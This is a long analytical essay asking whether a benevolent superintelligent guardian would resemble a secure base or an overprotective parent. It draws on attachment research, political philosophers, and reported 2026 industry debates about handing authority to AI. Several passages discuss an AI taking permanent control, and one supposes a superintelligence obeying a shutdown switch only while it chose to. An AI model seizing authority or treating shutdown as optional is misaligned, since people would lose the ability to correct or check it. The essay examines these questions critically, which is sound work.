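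How overprotected people respond to trouble may matter more than how anxious they are on average. McGill University's *Students with overprotective parents are more vulnerable to anxiety during their transition* (2025) describes a study in which Lidia Panier and colleagues at McGill and the University of California, Los Angeles, asked 240 first-year students about how their parents had treated them, their anxiety symptoms, and stressful events since starting university, such as housing problems or the loss of someone close. Students who had experienced more of these events tended to be more anxious, and the link was stronger for those who remembered their parents as more overprotective. Stressful events had no reliable link with anxiety among students who remembered little overprotection. Under the secure-base model, having had caring parents should soften the effect of stress, but the study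 found no reliable effect of this kind.

This fits the idea that overprotected children miss practice they will need later. But the students had just begun a stage of life in which their parents could do less for them, whereas a guardian might never leave. If overprotection harms people mainly when it ends, people under a permanent guardian could avoid most of the harm. To avoid all of it, they would need the guardian to deal with bereavement, rejection and failed exams too. It could hardly do that without running their lives, and however powerful it was, it could not make one person love another back. People would still need to cope with such things, and they might have had less practice.

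It is also unclear how far overprotection causes any of this. *A Systematic Review of "Helicopter Parenting" and Its Relationship With Anxiety* (Vigdal and Brønnick, 2022) examined 38 studies of adolescents and adults. Most found a link with anxiety or depression, but only five followed people over time, and none of those was good enough to establish that the overprotection came first. All 38 relied on questionnaires, and 31 asked only the children, so some of the link may exist because anxious people remember their parents as more intrusive. Panier's team gave a similar warning and noted that parents may become watchful because a child is fearful. Experiments and twin studies can better separate the two directions. Whatever the direction, parenting of all kinds accounted for only about 4% of the variation in children's anxiety in earlier reviews cited by Rapee and colleagues.

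A defender of the overprotective-parent model can fairly answer that these studies compare more protective parents with less protective ones, and that even the most protective parent misses nearly everything. A guardian could prevent far more than any parent in the samples. The effect might grow steeply at levels of protection no family has reached, or it might level off, and we cannot tell which from correlations in ordinary families.

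### Tocqueville and Mill on kindly rulers

Two nineteenth-century political writers worried that protected people might be perfectly comfortable but unable to govern themselves. Anxiety questionnaires would also fail to detect this problem.

In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville described the kind of despotism he thought democratic countries should fear. He imagined a crowd of equal and isolated citizens, each absorbed in small pleasures. An "immense and tutelary power" stands above them, provides for their enjoyments and watches over their fate. It is mild and seldom forces anyone to do anything, but it constantly restrains people from acting, so they have less and less occasion to use their own will.

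Tocqueville thought such a power would resemble a parent's if its purpose were to prepare people for adulthood, but that its purpose is instead to keep them in childhood for good. His objection therefore applies to a father who still drives his twenty-five-year-old son everywhere, but not to good parents, who use their great power over their children to make themselves unnecessary.

He also described a political version of Rapee's cycle. When a government takes over work that citizens used to do through associations, they lose the habit of organizing themselves and then need the government to do still more. The history of democracies since then only partly supports this. Sweden and Denmark have had very large welfare states for decades, and their citizens are still unusually likely to join clubs, unions and charities. But they also elect the governments that look after them, and can vote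 them out.

John Stuart Mill's argument in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) comes closer to the case of a superintelligence. Mill was answering the common saying that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if the monarch were sure to be good. He pointed out that the monarch would also have to be all-seeing, informed at all times about how every part of the country was run. Mill granted all this for the sake of argument, called such a ruler superhuman, and asked, "What sort of human beings can be formed under such a regimen?"

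Mill expected people ruled by a good despot to become passive. Few would think hard about public questions if their conclusions could change nothing. They would also stop caring about their country, because people become attached to things by doing something for them. Mill compared leaving things to the government with leaving them to Providence, since in both cases people stop concerning themselves with the matter and accept bad results as they would bad weather. He concluded that in a reasonably advanced country a good despot does more harm than a bad one, because a good one weakens people's energies more.

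Mill's argument is strong because it does not rely on the ruler making mistakes. Most objections to rule by an AI system weaken as the system becomes wiser and kinder, but his gets stronger, because people have even less reason to think for themselves when the ruler is always right. He supported it with historical comparisons, not a systematic test, and he may have overestimated how much most people's minds depend on politics, since someone shut out of public life can still use their mind to raise children, build boats or study beetles.

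Mill did accept paternal rule for peoples he considered backward. He thought they might need "leading-strings", the straps that adults once used to hold up toddlers, so long as the purpose was to teach them to walk alone. He had spent his career in the East India Company, and he used this kind of reasoning to defend British rule in India. This example shows the danger of relying on a guardian's promise to withdraw when people are ready. The guardian decides what counts as ready, and a people with no practice in governing itself can always seem to need more time.

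### A guardian that rarely acts

One obvious reply is that Tocqueville and Mill feared control. Tocqueville's power covers daily life with a network of small rules, and Mill's despot manages a whole nation's affairs. A guardian that stops one plague in a generation does neither, and most people would live their whole lives without it interfering in anything they did.

The reply works well for private life. The boy lost his practice because his father went into the shop, so a guardian that never goes in would not take practice away. The studies of overprotection don't count against this reply either, because they measured what parents did, such as trying to control everything. To apply the psychological argument to a guardian that rarely acts, one would have to show that just expecting help makes people less capable. Expecting help can make them less careful. A woman who believes a guardian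 will cover her losses may not keep savings in reserve. But she still runs her business and learns from it, so she would be reckless, not timid like an overprotected person.

Mill's argument holds up better because some tasks are shared by everyone. Epidemiologists, weapons inspectors and diplomats now work to prevent pandemics and nuclear war, and voters sometimes frighten their governments into acting. If a guardian dealt with these threats reliably, that work would come to seem pointless. Able students would choose other careers, and politicians could neglect arms control without losing votes. People might remain as competent as before in their own lives while humanity lost the ability to look after its own survival. This would require only a few interventions, or even none, if people were confident that the guardian would act.

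That loss would matter more if the guardian could fail or change for the worse, because people would then need the old skills after losing them. They could keep some of these skills through exercises, as airline pilots practise emergencies in a simulator. But pilots have to pass those tests to keep their licences, and a government would find it hard to keep paying thousands of people to rehearse for a disaster nobody expected.

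The argument about growing protection would also apply, since a guardian that rarely acts today may act more often later. A critic who relies on this argument has to explain why the guardian would become less restrained. The most likely reason is pressure from the people it protects. The first time it let a preventable earthquake kill a hundred thousand people because the species was not at risk, many survivors would want it to lower its threshold for acting, and it would be hard to tell them that they were better off learning to cope.

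## The case that neither kind of parent is the right model

Suppose a guardian resisted this pressure and never lowered its threshold for intervening, and in a hundred years no danger crossed that threshold, so the guardian did nothing. People would keep the skills they used in private life, and some might be bolder for knowing the guardian was there, but some philosophers would still call these people unfree.

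Neither kind of parent is a good model for the complaint about living under a protector's power, because hardly anyone objects to a small child living under an adult's power. Other critics of the comparison point out that children grow up, or doubt that a machine could care for people as a parent does.

### Power that nobody uses

In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow bases the complaint on the work of Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of republicanism. In philosophy, this is the view that a free person is someone who has no master. On Pettit's definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

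- It has the capacity to interfere with the other.
- It can do so arbitrarily, meaning at its own pleasure, without having to follow the other's interests as the other sees them.
- The interference would affect choices that the other is in a position to make.

Whether to run the risky business would be the woman's own choice, but a guardian could close it tomorrow. Only the guardian's own judgement prevents it from doing so, which makes its power arbitrary. Domination depends on what the guardian *could* do, so the guardian dominates her even if it wishes her well and never interferes. Sparrow writes, "The pets of kind owners are still pets," and republican theorists have long made the same point about a slave whose master is kind and gives no orders.

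One objection is that a guardian committed to people's interests would not be acting arbitrarily, since it would close the business only if that were good for her. Sparrow answers that this describes a benevolent dictator. Following Pettit, he holds that power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can contest its use and, if they remain unconvinced, check it. Citizens can argue with a government and, as a last resort, overthrow it. People could also argue with a superintelligence, and it might listen, but they could not stop it if it disagreed.

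Sparrow sees some merit in having the guardian carry out what people decide after discussion, since AI can clearly help people achieve their own goals. But they would still depend on its willingness to keep taking instructions. He responds similarly to the suggestion that its designers could guarantee it would never *want* to harm anyone, because it would still be able to if it did want to. He concedes that a design which made such a desire impossible would preserve human freedom, but he doubts that anyone could impose it on a superintelligence. It would also be dangerous to lock in a machine's idea of what is good for people, because that idea might differ from theirs.

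A better reply is that most people are already dominated in this sense. A farmer in Kenya has no vote in Washington, Moscow or Beijing, yet the leaders there could start a nuclear war that ruined her harvests and starved her family. If a guardian made such a war impossible, it would free her from several powers she can't check while subjecting her to another. It is hard to say whether that would leave her freer, because the new power would be far greater than the old ones but also far less likely to hurt her. Pettit's definition allows for degrees of domination but gives no method for adding them up in cases like this. Sparrow accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, and asks only that they recognise the prospect as a threat.

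Domination also weakens the secure-base model less than it might seem. A one-year-old is almost completely in its mother's power, and it explores anyway. Sparrow thinks adults would respond differently to a superintelligence, because they would have a strong incentive to pander to it and would find it harder to make plans while worrying about how it might react. Employees of an unpredictable boss often behave this way, but they do so because flattery sometimes works and the boss's moods affect what he does. If a guardian had treated flatterers and critics alike for fifty years, most people would probably stop flattering it and worrying about its reactions. They could then be adventurous while still being dominated, and a republican would say that the secure-base model doesn't account for what is wrong with their lives.

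The guardian also differs from a parent in a way that favours Sparrow. Relatives, teachers and courts can step in against a bad mother, but nobody could step in against a bad guardian unless there were others as powerful.

### Kant on paternal government

Immanuel Kant wrote in his 1793 essay on theory and practice that a government founded on benevolence towards the people, like a father's towards his children, would be the greatest conceivable despotism. It would treat its subjects as minors who cannot tell what is good for them, and they would have to wait for the head of state to judge how they ought to be happy.

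Mill and Tocqueville disliked kindly rulers largely because they thought such rulers harm people's characters. A clever enough guardian might avoid that harm, for example by setting people just enough problems to keep them energetic. Kant would still object, because he thought nobody may force an adult to be happy in someone else's way, even if it works. Studies of anxious students therefore could not settle the matter for him.

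Sparrow counts the ability to overthrow a government as the ultimate safeguard of freedom, but Kant, in the same essay where he criticized paternal government, denied that subjects may ever rebel, even against a tyrant. His criticism concerns the purpose for which a ruler uses force, so it doesn't apply to a guardian that has enormous power and never uses it to improve anyone against their will.

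This leaves room for much protection. Kant thought the state should use force to stop people from violating each other's freedom, so a guardian that stopped a murder or the release of an engineered plague would not be treating anybody as a child. Holding up a collapsing bridge forces nothing on the people crossing it. Warning a climber about loose rock leaves the decision to her, but the guardian becomes paternal if it bars her from the mountain for her own good.

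If a town votes to stay on the slopes of a volcano, a guardian that moves everyone out is paternal towards the adults who voted to stay, but it also rescues their children, who had no vote, and perhaps some neighbours who voted to leave and couldn't afford to. Nearly all large disasters threaten both people who chose the risk and people who didn't, so Kant's principle is much easier to apply to steep climbs than to threats to the species.

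### Children who never catch up

Parents have power over their children for a while, and both expect it to end. People might never become a superintelligence's equals, which is a problem for the version of the analogy where AI raises a more capable humanity.

John Locke made a similar argument against absolute monarchy. Sir Robert Filmer had defended it by arguing that kings rule their subjects as fathers rule their families. Locke replied in 1689 that children are not born in a full state of equality, "though they are born to it". Parents may govern a child only because it can't yet govern itself, and their authority ends when it can. On this view, someone who claims a father's authority over people who will never grow up has misunderstood why fathers have it.

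A secure base doesn't seem to need eventual equality in order to work. A baby explores from a mother who is far more capable, and the mechanism that Ainsworth and Bowlby described depends on her availability, whatever the baby may become. As Bowlby insisted, adults keep attachment figures for life. Most of these are partners and close friends who take turns protecting each other, which is the kind of adult security Blatz admired. But some adults also draw security from God, though they will never be God's equal and few hope to be. Since the 1990s the psychologist Lee Kirkpatrick has argued that many believers relate to God as an attachment figure, turning to God in distress and facing life with more confidence because they expect help.

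Most believers would not see a superintelligence as much like God, since they generally think that God made them and is entitled to judge them. Still, the example of God makes it doubtful that inequality alone prevents an adult from having a secure base. Even if people feel secure enough to try, a permanent protector may change what learning is worth to them.

Locke's argument also contains an answer to the objection. He held that a son becomes free when he has enough reason to run his own life, which many sons have without ever becoming as wise as their fathers. By that standard most adults have already grown up, however far a superintelligence surpasses them. Similarly, a man who can't follow his doctor's reasoning is still entitled to refuse the operation. If so, the guardian can be available to them, but it has no parental authority over them to give up.

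Being a competent adult, though, depends on how complicated the world is as well as on a person's abilities. A competent adult of 1950 could understand a mortgage and roughly follow an election. If AI systems made finance and politics far more complicated, today's adults might be in the position of children, without having become any less able. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears something like this, that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). A guardian that wanted people to remain adults would have to keep at least part of the world simple enough for them to run.

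### Whether a machine could care like a mother

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Paul Thagard raises a different objection to Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts: maternal care rests on a biology that machines lack. In mammals, hormones such as oxytocin help to start and sustain a mother's care around birth, and her attention to her baby is tied to feelings in her own body. Without this biology, a computer might speak convincingly about loving humanity but have no disposition to protect people when doing so required sacrifice.

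This is a serious objection to Hinton's plan, because nobody can simply copy the mechanism from mothers into software. It is a weaker objection to the idea that people could feel secure under a guardian. To feel secure, people must expect help, and they expect it from plenty of things that don't love them. A sailor relies on a lifeboat crew without supposing that they love him. If a guardian reliably came when people needed it, many would count on it whatever its motive. Its motive would matter most in situations its designers had not foreseen, because its past record would be a poor guide to how it would act in them.

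Real maternal care may not be the best model. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy showed in *Mother Nature* (1999) that mothers, human and animal, adjust their commitment to their circumstances and sometimes abandon an infant they have little chance of raising. Mothers also favour their own children over other people's. A guardian of eight billion people would need to be far more impartial than a mother, and it shouldn't give up on the people who are hardest to help.

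The legal scholar Sherman Clark argues that there are more possible stances than parent or enemy. A doctor knows far more than her patient, but normally needs his consent to treat him. A trustee controls someone else's money and has to answer to a court for how he uses it. These relationships combine unequal knowledge with a duty to respect the weaker party, and they are better models for adults than a mother and her baby. But the two parental models would still be relevant. A patient may attempt a long walk because his doctor is a phone call away, or give up walking because she fusses over every ache. A guardian that resembled a doctor could have either effect.

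Thagard's criticism is therefore mainly about whether developers could build a caring guardian, while Clark's is about what they should aim for. Sparrow thinks concern for freedom gives us strong reason to halt research that might lead to a superintelligence. Someone could agree with him and still believe that people would explore more under a guardian if somebody built one.

Many people in the AI industry doubt that halting is still an option. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI lab who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule everyone permanently. He would have preferred a different outcome, but thought this one much better than everybody dying. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, calls the expectation that AI will take control a "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent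 Consensus”* (2026), he told an audience at Harvard that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, though they don't necessarily think it is good. If it is inevitable, people can only choose between a kind master and an unkind one, and nearly everyone would choose the kind one. But if people stop looking for alternatives because they expect AI to take control, they may make that outcome more likely.

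### Who would keep the last word

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to the reasoning she described, once an AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, which they think should replace most human driving once statistics show they are safer.

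Mills connected this view with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

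Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that Amodei said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that neither efficiency nor security would justify giving up self-determination. He objected that the report blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

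The earlier remarks and the answer can be consistent if the life-critical cases are tasks rather than acts of governing. An AI surgeon might decide where to cut while a legislature decides whether hospitals may use it. Driving a car is likewise a task, but deciding whether people may still drive themselves is part of governing. Amodei's refusal to trade self-determination for security is close to Kant's thinking, since it holds even where the trade would save lives.

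A guardian would be carrying out a task if it stopped a particular plague, but it would be governing if it decided how dangerous something must be before it steps in. Earthquake survivors would press it to change that threshold. If people set the threshold themselves, they would be choosing how much protection to live under, which no small child does. They might still have little real say, because if only the guardian understood a new virus well enough to estimate the danger, legislators would have to rely on its estimate to know when their own rule applied.

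Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct gives people the final say more directly. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide the company's models from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

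A guardian that followed such a code would have to abandon a rescue halfway through if an authorized person told it to. That is a serious drawback when the person is mistaken, and a worse one when he is a tyrant. If only a few executives controlled the off switch, everyone else would be subject to them, and Pettit's objection would apply to the executives instead of the guardian. He wanted people in every part of society to be able to challenge the use of power. Sparrow could add that a superintelligence would obey the switch only as long as it chose to.

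In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI labs to agree on the limits, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Of these proposals, this one comes closest to removing the capacity to interfere, the first of Pettit's conditions. It would also narrow the gap in capability that makes people look like permanent children.

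A limited guardian might resemble a police force, which can overpower any gang but not the whole population. It could probably stop terrorists from releasing a plague, and people acting together could still stop the guardian. But it might lose to a stronger AI built by someone who had ignored the limit. Keeping a guardian weak enough for people to overrule becomes harder as they want it to handle more dangers.

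## Which features separate a secure base from overprotection

A secure base and an overprotective parent are both powerful and both care, but they behave differently on an ordinary day. Limiting a guardian's power would not settle its everyday behaviour, though it would help to decide who wins if the guardian and the people it protects disagree. To know which of the two a guardian would resemble, we need to know which parts of a protector's behaviour help people to explore and which hold them back.

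In 2010 the psychologists Brooke Feeney and Roxanne Thrush proposed that a secure base for an adult is available when needed, doesn't interfere unnecessarily, and encourages exploration. They tested the idea on 167 married couples, who came to the laboratory twice. The spouses reported how they dealt with each other's exploration and took part in a filmed exploration activity, which independent observers scored. All three features strongly predicted how people explored.

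Two more features matter for a guardian. One is how well it responds to a call for help, since a protector can be easy to reach and still respond badly. The other is whether it protects people from real hazards, including those they haven't noticed and so can't call about. An engineered plague would usually be one of these unnoticed hazards.

It is hard to test the features separately because they tend to occur together. A husband who encourages his wife is usually available to her too. Feeney and Thrush also didn't tell the spouses how to behave, so people who explored confidently may have given their spouses less reason to interfere. Even experiments often change several features at once. *Manualised Attachment-Based Interventions for Improving Caregiver-Infant Relationships* describes a programme for mothers its organisers considered at risk. When the children were two, these mothers were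 more responsive, encouraged autonomy more and intruded less than mothers who had received the usual services. Their children also coped more securely with separation, but nobody can tell which of the changes in the mothers' behaviour was responsible.

### Being available and merely being present

James Sorce and Robert Emde came closest to isolating availability, in a 1981 experiment with 15-month-old babies. Every baby played in an unfamiliar room with its mother present, but half of the mothers read a newspaper. The babies whose mothers weren't reading showed more pleasure and explored more. The mothers' presence alone can't explain this difference.

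A mother reading a newspaper would still have leapt up if a shelf had started to fall on her baby, just as the other mothers would have, but her baby may not have known that. If so, the experiment supports the idea that exploration depends on *expecting* help, and the newspaper mattered because it made help look less likely. Or the babies may have wanted their mothers' interest for its own sake. A mother who isn't reading can smile back when her baby holds up a toy, which makes playing with the toy more fun.

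If people only need to expect help, a guardian with a good record could stay out of sight, since adults don't need to see a fire engine to believe that one would come. If they also need someone to take an interest in what they are doing, a guardian that waited silently for disasters would give them only part of what an attentive mother gives her baby. We can't tell from Sorce and Emde's experiment which explanation is right, because the newspaper reduced both the mother's apparent readiness to help and her interest.

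### Answering a call for help

Ainsworth defined sensitivity as a combination of several skills, and its correlation of about 0.25 with security is for all of them together. Susan Woodhouse, a psychologist at Lehigh University, and three colleagues wanted to know whether a mother could be bad at many of these skills and still have a secure baby.

*Secure Base Provision* (2020) studied 83 babies from low-income families. Researchers visited each home three times, for half an hour each time, when the baby was between seven and nine months old, and assessed the baby's attachment in the laboratory at 12 months. According to the university's account of the research, White's *Susan Woodhouse*, they had selected babies with very irritable temperaments.

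When a baby cried, the researchers gave the mother credit if she held the baby against her chest until it was fully calm, even if she had been slow to pick it up. When the baby wasn't crying, they looked at whether she let it explore without interrupting and seemed calmly available while it did. She also had to avoid frightening the baby and protect it from real dangers.

Babies tended to be secure if their mothers soothed them in this way in at least half of the crying episodes. Woodhouse proposes that a baby learns from how its crying usually ends. If its mother generally soothes it in the end, the baby can count on her, even though she is often late or says the wrong thing first.

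The researchers chose one half in advance, reasoning that a baby would trust a mother who came through more often than not. Their result fits this reasoning, but it doesn't show that 50% is enough and 40% is too little. It also applies only to ordinary crying. Woodhouse said that a single really frightening act, including some failures to protect the baby from danger, could make it insecure. A guardian could probably keep people's trust while ignoring half of their complaints, but not if it failed to protect them from half of all plagues.

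White reports that providing a secure base raised a baby's chance of being secure from about 30% to 71%. The two percentages add up to about 100, which suggests that they were converted from a correlation of about 0.41, as De Wolff and van IJzendoorn did with their own result, and are not counts of babies. At that correlation, mothers' scores and babies' security share about 17% of their variation. In the low-income families De Wolff and van IJzendoorn reviewed, the correlation for sensitivity was only 0.15, which means a shared variation of about 2%. Woodhouse's team probably compared these two shares to arrive at an effect "eight times larger" than that of sensitivity.

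The team's score predicted security even after they controlled for sensitivity, which did not itself significantly predict security in their sample. The lack of a significant result for sensitivity means little, because with only 83 pairs a correlation has to reach about 0.22 to be significant, and they had no reason to expect one that high. The small sample also makes their main result uncertain. If they found a correlation of 0.41, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6.

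Woodhouse started a larger study. Lehigh University's *Fostering A Secure Attachment* reports that more than 100 mothers and babies had enrolled and that she expected to finish by February 2017. No replication seems to have appeared since. For now, the finding about half the time is a promising result from one small study of irritable babies.

Other research supports her view that speed matters less than attachment researchers once thought. Ainsworth and Bell had reported that babies in Baltimore cried less later on if their mothers responded promptly. Hubbard and Van IJzendoorn set out to repeat that study in the Netherlands in *Does Maternal Responsiveness Increase Infant Crying?* Their results from 50 families, published in 1991, showed that babies whose mothers ignored more of their crying in the first weeks later cried less often. These babies may have learned to settle small upsets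 themselves, but they might also have stopped expecting an answer, so less crying doesn't prove that they were secure.

Holding a baby may itself affect attachment. *Delivering Clinically on Our Knowledge of Oxytocin and Sensory Stimulation* describes an experiment in which some mothers received a soft baby carrier when their babies were born and others received a plastic seat. The mothers with carriers became more responsive, but this did not explain all of the difference in attachment between the two groups of babies. The result supports Woodhouse's emphasis on chest-to-chest soothing, but it also makes her study a poorer guide to a superintelligence, which would have to reassure adults without holding them.

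A protector also has to keep responding. *Infant and preschool attachment, continuity and relationship to caregiving sensitivity* followed Australian children from the age of one to four. Children who lost their secure attachment tended to have mothers who had become less sensitive, while the mothers of those who gained it had tended to become more sensitive. If these children are any guide, people with reason to trust a guardian after fifty good years would still lose that trust if the guardian neglected them for long.

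### Not interfering

Some of the mothers in Woodhouse's study found it hard to leave a contented baby alone. They kept it within arm's length, redirected its play when there was no danger, or turned its head to make it look at them. "In really intrusive parenting, if we saw that, the baby was insecure," Woodhouse said.

If she is right, a protector can't make up for intruding by staying close. These mothers were always within reach, but their babies still could not use them as a secure base. Attachment research and overprotection research would then agree on this point, although the first measures security in babies and the second mostly measures anxiety in older children. However, few of the 83 mothers can have been very intrusive, so a larger study might find exceptions.

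Interference is harder to define with teenagers, because questionnaires on overprotection mix very different acts. Ryan, Zimmer-Gembeck and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Correlates of Demanding and Responsive Features in Helicopter and Overprotective Parenting*, gave 701 Australian parents of 16- to 19-year-olds two common questionnaires, one on helicopter parenting and one on overprotection. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer alike. After they dropped four questions that fitted poorly, the other 21 fell into two groups.

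The first group, called Demanding overprotection, has 13 statements, such as "I find it hard to let my child have privacy" and one about taking over a child's tasks before the child has had a chance to try. The second group, called Responsive overprotection, has eight, mostly about stepping in when a child is in difficulty, such as "I always try to fix difficult situations for my child".

Parents who scored high on one tended to score high on the other (a correlation of 0.56), but only Demanding overprotection was associated with anxiety in the child.

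| Correlation with | Demanding | Responsive |
|---|---|---|
| Child's anxiety | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Child's antisocial behaviour | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Parent's anxiety | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Parent's support for autonomy | -0.29 | 0.12 |

Ryan and her colleagues also recalculated the link between each kind of overprotection and the child's anxiety, comparing parents with the same score on the other kind. Demanding overprotection then had a correlation of 0.18 with anxiety, and Responsive overprotection had one of -0.10. The second correlation is negative only because the calculation removes Responsive overprotection's overlap with the demanding kind. Before that, it had no link with anxiety, so the result doesn't show that rescuing teenagers makes them calmer. The safer conclusion is that parents can fix many of their children's problems without having more anxious children, as long as they don't also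 take over everything else.

This fits poorly with the overprotective-parent model. In the story, the father bought the bread to help his nervous son out of a difficult situation, and the son's anxiety grew because of it. Ryan's results suggest that this kind of help is mostly harmless in teenagers, or that its harm is too small or too slow for such a survey to detect. They don't rule the story out, because the parents answered for both themselves and their children, and only once. The survey also didn't establish whether the children had asked for help or could have managed without it. For example, going with a sixteen-year-old to the doctor counts towards Responsive overprotection, but many sixteen-year-olds would be glad of the company.

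A much larger analysis by some of the same researchers, *Intrusive Parenting and Adolescent Internalizing and Externalizing Symptoms* (Ryan, Zimmer-Gembeck and colleagues, 2026), combined 231 studies of people aged 13 to 25 and compared intrusion with other kinds of control. Intrusive parenting had a correlation of 0.24 with internalizing symptoms, such as anxiety and depression, and 0.22 with externalizing symptoms, such as aggression.

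These figures are higher than the 0.14 and 0.15 that Zhang and Ji found for overparenting, partly because "intrusive parenting" here includes psychological control. Studies of psychological control found a stronger link with internalizing symptoms than studies of helicopter parenting did. A mother who phones her son's university about his marks is intruding. If she also tells him his failing is breaking her heart, she is using psychological control, which seems to be worse for him.

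A guardian could intrude constantly without using guilt or threatening to withdraw its affection, so the full 0.24 probably overstates the effect of its intrusions. But the kind of parenting explained only a small part of the variation between studies. Chance could not account for most of that variation, and the researchers could not say what caused it.

### Encouraging people to try

A protector could be available and never interfere, yet not care whether anyone attempts anything. Feeney's later work suggests that encouragement also matters. *Supportive Relationships Linked to Willingness to Pursue Opportunities* (Monahan, 2017) describes a laboratory study of 163 married couples by Feeney and three colleagues. They gave one spouse a choice between solving a simple puzzle and competing for a prize, and recorded the couple discussing it. People were substantially more likely to compete if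 their partners encouraged them, and more often chose the puzzle if their partners discouraged them or doubted their ability.

Six months later, those who had competed reported more personal growth and happiness than those who had not. Perhaps people who accept a challenge in a laboratory also accept challenges elsewhere, or were already doing better. Either explanation is more plausible than the contest itself, which is unlikely to have made people happier for half a year. Partners may also have based their encouragement on what they knew about each other. A wife who has often seen her husband lose his temper at board games has some reason to steer him towards the simple puzzle.

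A superintelligence would have far better reasons for its doubts than any spouse, which could make it more discouraging. If it told a young novelist truthfully that her book had a 2% chance of finding a publisher, she might never write a second. If it praised every plan, people would learn to ignore the praise. The most supportive partners in Feeney's study did something in between. They were enthusiastic about the opportunity, reassured their spouses, and talked about what there was to gain.

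Encouragement may also do more good than practical help. *Flourishing Together* cites a meta-analysis of couples by Laura Vowels and Katherine Carnelley, in which affirming and responsive support helped people progress towards their goals more than practical support did. This supports the hope that a guardian could help people without doing things for them.

Encouragement is part of autonomy support. In *Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting*, Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues tested whether autonomy support is just the absence of control. They combined 238 studies, with more than 126,000 participants, and estimated the effects of both kinds of parenting together, so each figure below is adjusted for the other kind.

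| | Child's well-being | Child's ill-being |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy support** | 0.26 | -0.14 |
| **Psychological control** | -0.07 (not significant) | 0.20 |

Parental support and control each had its own effect. Support was tied more closely to well-being (such as vitality and satisfaction with life), and control to ill-being (anxiety, depression and negative feelings). So the two aren't opposite ends of one scale. If they were, we could work out how supportive a parent was from how controlling they were, and neither measure would add anything to the other.

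Parents who stop using guilt and threats may therefore have less anxious children without having notably happier ones. Similarly, a guardian that simply left people alone might avoid doing harm but miss most of the good it could do. The analogy is loose, because Bradshaw and colleagues measured psychological control, not overprotection. But in Ryan's survey of Australian parents, Demanding overprotection and support for autonomy correlated at only -0.29, so some parents take over a great deal and also encourage their children to speak their minds. About three quarters of the studies Bradshaw's team combined collected all their data at one time, and the link between control and ill-being was not significant when outside observers, such as teachers, judged the parents. Some of the link may therefore arise because unhappy children describe their parents more harshly.

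### Protecting people from real hazards

Stopping a baby from crawling off a changing table interrupts its exploration but is not intrusive. Woodhouse's team made an exception for safety when they scored interruptions, and they marked a mother down if she walked away from the changing table or let an aggressive sibling hurt the baby. Their definition of a secure base therefore requires a mother to protect her baby, even when that means interrupting it.

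Evidence that protection matters separately from the other features is thin. The most striking result comes from *On the risks of secure attachment in infancy* (Hill, Wright and colleagues, 2023), a study of children whose caregivers were living with violence between the parents. Secure attachment at 14 months, together with a strong tendency to approach the caregiver, predicted irritability in childhood and depression in adolescence, whereas secure attachment usually goes with better mental health. One explanation is that going to someone for comfort does little good if it brings the child closer to danger.

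If that explanation is right, feeling secure is good for people only when the protector can protect them. Blatz's condition that a child's trust be "deserved" would then apply to the protector's power as well as its intentions. People who trusted a well-meaning AI system more than its abilities warranted could end up worse off than if they had been wary of it.

Protective behaviour also has different effects when the danger is real. In a study that Ryan and colleagues mention, children with concussion who had more overprotective parents were more anxious but recovered slightly better. A child with a head injury should probably stay off the football pitch for a while, even if being kept off makes him nervous.

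Better evidence may never come, because researchers can't deliberately leave some children in danger to see what happens. A mother lets her daughter climb a tree partly because she hasn't seen the rotten branch. A superintelligent guardian would notice so many hazards like this that it would have difficulty deciding when not to step in, since almost everyone agrees that real hazards justify protection.

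### Whether the same act is intrusive everywhere

Rothbaum suspected that Japanese mothers show sensitivity by anticipating a need, which an American researcher might score as intrusion. Woodhouse's team tried to avoid a similar mistake within the United States. They gave no credit for a sweet tone of voice or for matching the baby's mood from moment to moment, both of which are often associated with white, middle-class families. A brisk, "no-nonsense" mother could therefore score as well as a gentle one.

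Comparisons between countries have found more similarity than Rothbaum's argument suggests. Bradshaw and colleagues found that the links they measured did not differ significantly by region, or by how much a country values individualism or deference to authority. Region made no significant difference in the 2026 meta-analysis of intrusive parenting either. But almost half of the studies in Bradshaw's analysis came from North America. Africa, South America and Oceania each had fewer than five studies of any one link, so the researchers could not include them in the comparison.

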